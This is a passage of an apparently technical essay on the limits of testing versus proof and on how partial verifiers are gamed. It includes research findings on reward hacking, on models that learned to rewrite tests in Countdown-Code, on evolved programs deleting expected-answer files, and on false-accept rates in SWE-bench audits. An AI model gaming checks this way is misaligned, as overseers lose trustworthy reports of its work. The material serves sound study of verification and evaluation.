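
To connect this with testing, choose any program p and build the following function from it:

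```python
def f(n):
    return 1 if stops_within(p, n) else 0
```

The function f runs a program p for n steps, then returns 1 if p has stopped and 0 if it has not. It always finishes. If the specification says that f must return 0 for every n, then f is correct exactly when p runs forever. Suppose a procedure could read any function and produce a finite set of tests guaranteed to fail whenever the function is wrong. Running those tests on f would show whether p ever stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every program, such a test-generating procedure cannot exist.

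Calude and colleagues use this construction to prove that every Π₁ claim has a finite set of tests that would settle it, but that no program can compute, for every such claim, how far the tests need to go. If the claim is false, the numbers up to the first counterexample are enough, and if it is true, any single number will do. Somebody checking Goldbach's conjecture might already have passed the necessary point without being able to tell.

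### When knowledge about the program helps

These results concern programs in general, but a few tests can be enough when much is already known about the program. For example, if a function has the form ax + b, its values at two different inputs determine it. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size.

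Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, found a class of programs for which one test is enough. These LISP programs only take nested lists apart and put the pieces together. They have no loops or conditions, and they never take apart a list they have built. If every item in the test input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. Two programs in the class that agree on such an input agree on every input for which they are defined.

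For ordinary programs, Budd and colleagues relied on a weaker assumption, that a competent programmer's code is either correct or close to correct. Tests then only have to rule out incorrect programs that are close to the correct one. This assumption may be reasonable for a person trying to write a sorting function, but it is much less reasonable for a search that keeps any program that passes the tests. Such a search could keep a lookup table of the test answers, which is not close to a correct sorting function.

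Bougé describes testing as a special case of proving, with one part that somebody must prove and another that a computer can run. In the one-byte example, somebody must prove that the 256 inputs are all the possible inputs, and in the LISP example, that the program belongs to the special class. A test suite without such an argument has only the part that a computer can run.

### Proving a loop correct for every input

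A proof can cover infinitely many inputs by following the structure of the program. Dijkstra gives a good example, a program that finds the remainder when a whole number a is divided by d, where a is at least 0 and d is greater than 0. In Python it looks like this:

```python
def remainder(a, d):
    r = a
    dd = d
    while dd <= r:
        dd = 2 * dd
    while dd != d:
        dd = dd // 2
        if dd <= r:
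            r = r - dd
    return r
```

With a = 23 and d = 5, the first loop doubles `dd` from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, and stops because 40 is greater than 23. The second loop halves `dd` to 20 and subtracts it from 23, leaving 3. It then halves `dd` to 10 and to 5, subtracting nothing because both are greater than 3. The result is 3, which is correct because 23 = 4 × 5 + 3.

That run is only a test. To prove the program correct, we have to show that for every allowed a and d it finishes with an r that is at least 0, is less than d, and differs from a by a multiple of d. Only one number meets all three conditions.

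The proof uses invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Throughout the program, `dd` is d multiplied by a power of 2, and a − r is a multiple of d. Both are true at the start, when `dd` equals d and r equals a. The first loop only doubles `dd`, so it preserves both. It must finish, because `dd` keeps growing while r stays the same, and when it finishes, 0 ≤ r < `dd`.

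This last fact is the main invariant of the second loop. Suppose it holds at the start of a pass. The program halves `dd`, which it can do exactly because `dd` is still d times at least one factor of 2. Now r is less than twice the new `dd`, and there are two cases:

1. If `dd` ≤ r, the program subtracts `dd` from r. Since r was at least `dd` and less than 2 × `dd`, the new r is at least 0 and less than `dd`.
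2. If `dd` > r, the program leaves r alone, and r is already less than `dd`.

Either way, 0 ≤ r < `dd` holds again at the end of the pass. The difference a − r is still a multiple of d, because the program only subtracts multiples of d from r. By induction, these facts hold after any number of passes. Each pass halves `dd`, so the loop eventually stops with `dd` equal to d. At that point 0 ≤ r < d, and r is the remainder.

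The argument does not depend on any particular a or d. Kang and Kim describe the general pattern, in which an invariant must hold in every starting state, remain true after every step, and rule out a violation of the specification. Each condition concerns a single state or step, so people can establish it from the code without following a complete run.

The finished proof is a finite piece of text. "Every run of this program gives the right answer" is a universal claim, but "this claim has a proof" is a Σ₁ claim, and the proof is its witness. A program such as the Lean kernel can check the proof, just as another program can check a drawing for triangles. An accepted proof covers every input, provided that certain conditions hold, including the exact arithmetic Dijkstra assumed.

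After proving a theorem about a very simple loop, Dijkstra admitted that the proof's "pomp and length" infuriated him too, and he did not suggest that programmers write one for every loop. Language models can now do some of this proof writing, as in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues.

A more basic limit is that some true universal claims have no proof in a given formal system, so a verifier that requires a proof will reject some correct programs. The halting theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, as the remainder example shows.

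### What a better proposer changes

Kang and Kim prove that even a sufficiently good AI model cannot get round these limits by knowing where to look. Consider a search loop that answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the verifier, and "no" if it reaches a set number of tries, which can vary by problem. The candidate might be a proof of a statement or an input that makes a program fail.

The loop answers "yes" only when it has found a witness, so only its "no" answers can be wrong. If no algorithm can decide which problems have a witness, the loop wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many problems that have one. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, we could list them in a table and add a rule that answers "yes" for every problem in it. The corrected loop would then be right about every problem, which is impossible.

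The argument applies to any proposer that a computer can run, whether it lists candidates in order or has trained on every proof ever written. A better proposer changes which candidates are tried first, so it can find more witnesses within the same budget, but it cannot make a "no" answer reliable for every problem. Removing the budget limit doesn't fix this. If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the loop finds a witness whenever one exists but runs forever on problems that have none.

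An unsuccessful search for a proof usually wastes only computing time, because mathematicians don't conclude from it that no proof exists. Failing to find bugs in a program can do more harm, since people may then rely on the program.

Kang and Kim's result follows from long-established theorems and concerns certainty across all problems. Infinitely many mistakes could still be a tiny share of the problems, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of them would matter. If a strong bug-finder finds no bugs in a program, that is better evidence of correctness than if a weak one finds none. But unless there is a known limit on where a bug could be, as there is when a program has only 256 possible inputs, a longer unsuccessful search does not prove that the program is correct.

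## What Goodhart's law predicts for each kind of verifier

A candidate that passes a partial verifier may still be wrong, but passing is evidence in its favour. The strength of that evidence depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of the proposer's candidates that are correct, and let f be the share of its wrong candidates that pass. If every correct candidate passes, then an accepted candidate is correct with probability

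p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a test suite passes 2% of wrong programs, so f = 0.02. On one problem, the proposer writes a correct program on 5% of its tries. Out of 100,000 tries, 5,000 are correct and pass, and 1,900 of the 95,000 wrong ones also pass, so about 72% of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder problem, where 0.1% of tries are correct, 100 correct programs pass along with 1,998 wrong ones, so about 5% of the accepted programs are correct. A complete verifier has f = 0, so all the programs it accepts are correct on both problems.

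Many verifiers also reject some correct candidates. If a share t of the correct ones pass, the formula becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f). A test suite that rejected half of the correct programs would lower the 72% to 57%.

### Trying again

The simplest search is independent resampling, which draws new candidates from the same proposer until one passes. More tries raise the chance that some candidate passes. But every try on a given problem has the same p and f, so a candidate that passes on the 500th try is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

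Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, gives an exact formula for this. Let a be the chance that a single try is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the search makes N tries and picks one accepted candidate at random, it ends up with a correct one with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a/s stays the same. In the example with p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, one try gives a correct result 5% of the time, ten tries 37%, and a hundred or even a million tries 72%. With a complete verifier that passes every correct candidate, one try would give 5%, ten tries 40%, and a hundred tries over 99%. The two verifiers give similar results after ten tries, so a short trial run may not reveal that one of them limits the search.

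Stroebl and colleagues made this argument in 2024, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying more often. As their verifier, they used the unit tests that come with HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They counted a program as a false accept if it passed those tests but failed HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks. HumanEval+ is itself a test suite, so the true number of false accepts can only be higher.

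Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases they were wrong so often that a weak model with unlimited tries could not match a single try by GPT-4o, then a strong model. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false accepts. A correct program earned one point, a false accept lost some number of points, and finding nothing scored zero. When a false accept lost four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the experiment, even with no penalty for computing. With a large enough penalty for false accepts, the best number of tries was zero.

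It may seem odd that more tries can hurt when each try on a problem is as good as the last. The reason is that problems differ. A search stops working on a problem once a program passes, and easy problems mostly drop out after a try or two. Later tries go to the hard problems, where p is low and a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues built a model of this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In it, 58% of the problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of all wrong programs. These figures imply the following:

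| Try | Hard problems, as a share of those still unsolved | Wrong programs, as a share of those accepted on this try |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

If a false accept costs as much as a correct program earns, the third try loses more than it gains.

*Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about mathematics, derives the same effect for a single problem. If the first accepted answer takes N tries, a natural estimate of the pass rate is 1/N. When the pass rate is low, false accepts can account for most of it. With f = 0.02, about 18% of accepted answers are wrong at a pass rate of one in 10, and about 80% at one in 40. Human experts rechecked a sample of accepted answers and found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of tries a problem needed.

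Iyengar found that f also depends on the proposer. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The two findings are compatible because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's, despite its much higher f.

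Asking a language-model judge several times and taking a majority vote does not always help either. The vote makes an accepted answer more trustworthy only if it lowers the ratio f/t. Iyengar tested this with eight judges on MATH-500, which contains competition math problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. This raised f/t slightly, so accepted answers became slightly less trustworthy. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the same change did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

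### Searches that learn from acceptance

How often wrong candidates pass depends on which ones the verifier accepts and how often the proposer produces them. Resampling does not change the proposer, but reinforcement learning and AlphaEvolve-style search do. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that accepted answers become more likely, and AlphaEvolve-style search builds new prompts from high-scoring programs.

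In the first example, 5% of candidates were correct, 1.9% were wrong but accepted, and 93.1% were rejected. Suppose training eliminates the rejected candidates and increases the other two groups in proportion. Then 72% of candidates are correct and 28% are wrong. The false-accept rate f rises from 2% to 100% because every wrong candidate now passes. But an accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as before, and the proposer is far more useful.

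The trouble starts when the two accepted groups grow at different rates. A verifier gives the same reward to a general method and to a trick that passes, and the trick may be much easier to learn. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Let q be the wrong share of accepted answers. Let c, w and r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a correct answer, a wrong but accepted answer and a rejected answer, meaning the directions in which changing the model's parameters raises each probability fastest. Then q grows exactly when

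(w − c) · (c − r) + q|w − c|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same. Wrong answers that pass contribute to training in proportion to how common they are, so training on them can make them more common still. The first term can have either sign, and is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrong answers that pass over correct ones. If it is negative enough to outweigh the second term, q shrinks.

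In simulations by Moya and colleagues, training improved correctness when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompts included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

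A learning search cannot exploit random errors in this way. Suppose a verifier randomly passes a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* shows that a correct answer then gets an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one gets f. As long as f + m is less than 1, correct answers still get more reward on average, so the errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. A model can learn to trigger an error only if the error depends on something in the answer, such as a phrase or an untested kind of input.

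Even then, exploitation isn't certain. In one case in *Checking the Checkers*, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward without hurting accuracy on other problems. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could rewrite the tests. Some went from almost no cheating to cheating on 80–90% of tries, but most models that had not seen examples of cheating never learned to cheat.

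Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to the training record can determine whether exploitation is under way. The record contains the problems, the answers and the verifier's decisions, which would all be the same whether or not the accepted answers were correct. Someone has to check some accepted answers by other means. In the digit experiment, checking a quarter of them and correcting the training accordingly brought correctness to 95.2%.

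### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways optimizing a measure can break its connection to a goal. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and so keeps everything that scores above some threshold on the measure. A pass-or-fail verifier is a simple case of this, where acceptance is the measure and the intended property is the goal.

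Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high measure also selects for measurement error. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally and follow bell curves, a candidate that measures 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average on the goal. With a partial verifier, the error comes from which conditions the tests happen to cover, since an incorrect candidate can pass if they miss the conditions where it fails. Such candidates make up a larger share of those accepted when correct ones are rare.

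*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to beat because Bayes's rule can correct for it. The acceptance formula makes that correction, but it gives only the expected number of wrong candidates among those accepted, not which ones they are. A complete verifier accepts no lucky candidates, but noise can return if the search then ranks the accepted candidates by a noisy score. For example, the program measured as fastest among 1,000 correct ones may rank first partly because the computer was less busy when it ran.

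In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may work well in normal weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Similarly, the three sorting tests may be enough to check a competent programmer's code, but a long search can find the lookup table. This variant therefore predicts that a partial verifier's error rate, measured on ordinary candidates, may hold for a while and then suddenly stop holding. A complete verifier's guarantee covers every candidate, including ones nobody imagined.

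The third variant, causal Goodhart, comes from acting on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. An evolved program that deletes the file of expected answers also bypasses the goal. Adding more answers to the file would not prevent this, so the prediction depends on what a candidate can alter, not on how many tests there are. A milder version occurs when a check relies on a sign of quality. Careful programmers may write both correct code and helpful comments, but rewarding a model for comments won't necessarily make its code correct.

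Even a verifier with a perfect specification is exposed to causal Goodhart if candidates can change the program that does the checking. Candidates have less opportunity to do this when a checker only reads a proof as data than when a test script runs the candidate's code alongside its own.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The agent may already have had those goals, or the regulator's incentives may have created them. The usual example of the second case is a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A model trained to win a verifier's acceptance resembles the cobra breeders because its goal also comes from the incentive it was given.

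A partial verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to how well it holds up against an adversary. A test suite might accept only one in a billion randomly chosen wrong programs and still fail every time against a proposer that can find one of the programs it wrongly accepts. A complete verifier rejects every candidate that violates the specification, but an adversary can still exploit what the specification omits. For example, a program could sort every list correctly and also send a copy of each list to a stranger.

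Continued optimization of a measure can stop helping the goal or start to harm it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law and prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Resampling on one problem behaves like the weak form, since the chance of a correct result levels off. The digit experiment looks like the strong form, since correctness collapsed while acceptance rose.

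### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely when a measure can be gamed. A policy is a complete way of behaving, such as everything a proposer does in response to its problems. Each policy has an average true reward and an average proxy reward, where the proxy is the measure that training uses. The pair of rewards is hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward.

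A measure that leaves something out is not always hackable. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. If it rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much.

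For verifiers, acceptance is the proxy and correctness is the true reward. A partial verifier is hackable because a proposer that always submits the same wrong but accepted candidate has a higher acceptance rate than one that is correct half the time and rejected otherwise. A complete verifier can also be hackable. Suppose a proof checker has a time limit, and proposer A always writes correct proofs that are too long to check in time. Proposer B writes short correct proofs half the time and nonsense the other half. Moving from A to B raises the acceptance rate from 0% to 50% and lowers correctness from 100% to 50%, even though the checker accepts only correct proofs.

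Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable when a policy may mix its actions in any proportions. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. For a single task with a pass-or-fail reward, a verifier is unhackable only if it never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, or if it accepts or rejects everything. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

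*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, because a search is unlikely to begin with complicated behaviour that is good but earns little reward. They also stress that a hackable measure won't necessarily lead to hacking.

Every candidate that a complete verifier accepts is correct, so the proposer's rate of correctness is at least as high as its acceptance rate. If 99% of its answers pass, at least 99% are correct. If a partial verifier accepts every correct candidate along with some wrong ones, the acceptance rate is only an upper limit on correctness, so the true figure may be 2% even when 99% pass. If the verifier also rejects some correct candidates, the acceptance rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

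### The argument that a complete verifier cannot be gamed

Some researchers make a stronger claim. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents training on automatic checks as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. If the verifier accepts a candidate, the candidate meets the specification.
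2. Any candidate that meets the specification has the intended property.
3. The code that carries out the check is correct.

If all three are true, every accepted candidate has the intended property, and no amount of searching can produce an exception.

The first premise holds for a proof checker that follows the rules of a sound logic and for a test suite that covers every possible input. It fails for most test suites, because the specification covers more inputs than the tests do. The premise holds for a compiler only when the specification is modest. A compiler can confirm that a program obeys the rules of its language, but a function that returns an empty list for every input also obeys them.

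Fresh random tests make f extremely small when the proposer can't predict them and every failure that matters is common. If a wrong program fails on at least 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But a program that fails on one input in a billion will almost always pass, and that input may be the one that matters. Freivalds's check avoids this problem because its error limit holds for every wrong matrix product.

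For proof checkers, the second premise is more doubtful than the first, because a formal statement may not match what its author meant. Defenders of the argument can reply that people usually settle on the statement before the search begins, so the proposer can't change it, and that experts can read a few lines much more easily than a proof of thousands of lines. This reply is strong for a famous conjecture that many mathematicians have examined.

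A proof checker's acceptance is weaker evidence that the intended theorem was proved when a search works through thousands of statements that few people have read. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 formal statements contain mistakes that make them trivial to prove, and the prover solves all 200 along with 98 (1%) of the 9,800 faithful statements. About two-thirds of the accepted proofs are then of faulty statements, even though only 2% of the statements were faulty and the kernel made no mistakes. This follows from the acceptance formula, with faulty statements in place of wrong candidates. Because the prover succeeds most often on easy statements, faulty ones tend to be overrepresented among its accepted proofs.

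The third premise can fail even for very simple checks. *Checking the Checkers* cites a tool for comparing mathematical answers that accepted an answer off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. A proof checker's kernel is also a program and may contain bugs. The best defence is that a kernel is small enough for experts to study and for others to write independent versions. A false proof would then have to get past two or more separate programs, which makes an undetected error much less likely, though the programs could still share a mistaken rule or receive the same badly translated statement.

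Training behaves as the argument predicts when researchers arrange for the premises to hold. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain decisions in a setting small enough to compute the correct reasons exactly. The models exploited verifiers that gave too much credit to padded explanations, but they did not exploit the exact verifier.

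### Predictions

The arguments above lead to predictions that evidence about real verifiers can confirm or refute:

1. Among candidates that pass a partial verifier, the wrong share should be larger on harder problems and on problems that needed more tries. If the share were the same everywhere, the tests would have to be catching a larger fraction of the wrong candidates on hard problems, and there is no general reason to expect that.

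2. False accepts should cluster in kinds of input and requirements that the check doesn't cover. In one case that Stroebl and colleagues found, a function that should have kept only the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained no decimals. This prediction would fail if most false accepts broke down on inputs much like the tested ones.

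3. When a search learns from a partial verifier, an error rate measured beforehand on ordinary candidates should often turn out too low. The increase should be greatest where the proposer already stumbles on an accepted shortcut from time to time. Purely random errors should mainly slow the search down.

4. As proposers improve, a fixed test suite should pass a larger fraction of their wrong candidates, even if their accepted candidates become more reliable overall. An audit of the suite that used an older model's mistakes would therefore become out of date.

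5. Tampering should appear where candidates can alter the files or programs that the check depends on. Blocking that access should stop it, while adding more tests of the same kind should not.

6. A longer or more determined search should not produce false accepts from a complete verifier. When an accepted proof turns out not to establish what people wanted, the cause should be in the formal statement or the trusted base. If independently written proof checkers kept accepting proofs of false formal statements, it would be wrong to treat such checkers as complete.

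7. Faulty formal statements should be more common among the problems that a prover solves than among all the problems it attempts. They should be especially common among supposedly hard problems that it solves quickly.

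## How much test suites let through

A test suite can't reveal its own false accepts. To find them, researchers have to recheck candidates that passed, using a stricter method such as more tests, a comparison with a human's solution or a review by people who know the code. The second check is imperfect too, so every published false-accept rate is an estimate.

### Repairs that remove the broken feature

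GenProg, the system that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, was also run on large C programs, including the PHP interpreter and libtiff, a library for handling TIFF images. For each bug, the program failed some of the tests in a suite, and GenProg searched for a change that made every test pass. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches and those from two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it repaired the bug.

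| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs.

The systems were supposed to keep only plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests, but faulty test scripts let others through. Of the 78 libtiff test scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", not that its output was correct. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. If a patch made the interpreter crash, the test script could crash too, and GenProg counted that as a pass.

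Most of the plausible patches were wrong because the suites tested too little. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting some code or leaving a function early. In one case, libtiff had a faulty safety check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. One test triggered the check wrongly, but no test verified that the check caught real overflows. The patches removed the check, which made every test pass and brought back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

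A programmer probably wouldn't make that repair, so the same suite might serve a human team well. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many of each as any of the three original systems.

They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger suites rejected the wrong patches they were designed to catch, but GenProg still didn't find correct ones. Its search space may have contained no correct patches for these bugs, or its search may have been too close to random to find them.

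Long and Rinard, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two later repair systems. They found that the changes a system could make typically included at most one correct patch for a bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, report that Long and Rinard observed that, as a result, a system that accepted an early passing patch could find fewer correct repairs when given more kinds of change to try.

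### Adding tests to HumanEval

Researchers often measured early coding models on HumanEval, which has only a few tests for each task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that expands such suites. A language model writes some new inputs, and a program makes many variations of them. EvalPlus discards inputs that the task doesn't allow and runs a reference solution on the rest to get the expected outputs.

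HumanEval+ has about 81 times as many tests as HumanEval, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that the added tests lowered the pass@k scores of 14 models by up to 15%. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes.

EvalPlus also produced a reduced suite that was 47 times smaller than HumanEval+ but caught wrong programs about as well. It must therefore have been less than twice the size of the original HumanEval. The improvement came mainly from a few well-chosen inputs.

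### Patches for real software issues

In each SWE-bench task, a model gets the text of an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before a human fixed the issue. The tests come from the human's fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others pass before and after the fix and are meant to catch accidental damage. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the 500 they judged sound as SWE-bench Verified.

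*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench runs only the test files changed in the human's fix, rather than the project's whole test suite. A patch that breaks something covered in another file can therefore still pass. The study ran all of each project's available tests on patches that had passed, and used a tool called PatchDiff to generate new tests on which a model's patch and the human's patch behave differently.

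*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the test suites and reran patches from the top 30 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard against them. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined patches by Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model. For each passing patch, an AI auditor tried to write a test that the patch failed and the human-written patch passed.

| Audit | Passing patches | Second check | Failed or flagged |
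|---|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 | All of the project's available tests | 68 (8%) |
| Same study | 877 | Generated comparison with the human's patch | 260 (30%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | Strengthened suites | 2,184 (20%) |
| Ma and colleagues | About 425 | New tests aimed at each patch | About 134 (32%) |

In Ma and colleagues' study, the pass rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2% of all 500 tasks. This drop of 26.8 percentage points is about 32% of the patches that had passed, not 26.8% as they report.

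Some of these patches may not be wrong. Two correct patches can behave differently when the issue leaves some behavior unspecified, and the human's patch may have quirks that nobody asked for. Wu and colleagues report that the PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of their flagged patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If that sample was typical, between 8% and 28% of all the passing patches were both flagged and wrong.

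The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 has the same weakness, because a failed test counted against a patch whenever the human's patch passed it. The figure could also be too low, since the auditor may have missed some errors. Still, harmless differences are unlikely to explain all these results, because the 68 patches that failed the projects' own tests broke behaviour that the developers had already chosen to protect.

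An example from Yu and colleagues involves Django, a web framework. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. Environment variables must be strings, so the human's patch converted the password to a string first, while 25 of the models' patches did not:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # human's patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # 25 accepted patches
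```

The original tests used only string passwords. The models' version fails if someone stores a password as a number, such as 12345. How much that matters depends on how Django's users store their passwords, which the issue didn't mention.

The program that reads the test results can also be wrong. UTBoost, an earlier audit that Wu and colleagues describe, found mistakes in how SWE-bench read its test logs. Correcting them changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified and 64 for SWE-bench Lite, before anyone added a test.

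### Would the maintainers merge it?

Software maintainers want more from a patch than a fix for the issue. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches without saying who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch and, if not, gave the main reason.

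Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that these projects had merged. They accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

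Some of those patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A working but badly written patch is a false accept if the intended property is "a maintainer would merge this", but not if it is "resolves the issue".

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

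The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The gap is evidence that the tests don't measure everything maintainers care about.

### Correct patches that fail

A test taken from a human's fix may require details that only the human knew. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82).

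In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request for diagrams that show type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. A patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed before any test ran.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, came from a change that fixed three issues. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed.

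Since OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. METR found fewer false rejects. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. That sample was small and not random, and it wasn't limited to the tasks that models fail most often, where over-strict tests are likely to be more common.

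A model may also pass over-strict tests because it remembers the original fix. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which it could have known only from its training data.

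OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and that a review by AI agents with a final human decision found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers found that some tests rejected valid solutions and others let incomplete ones pass.

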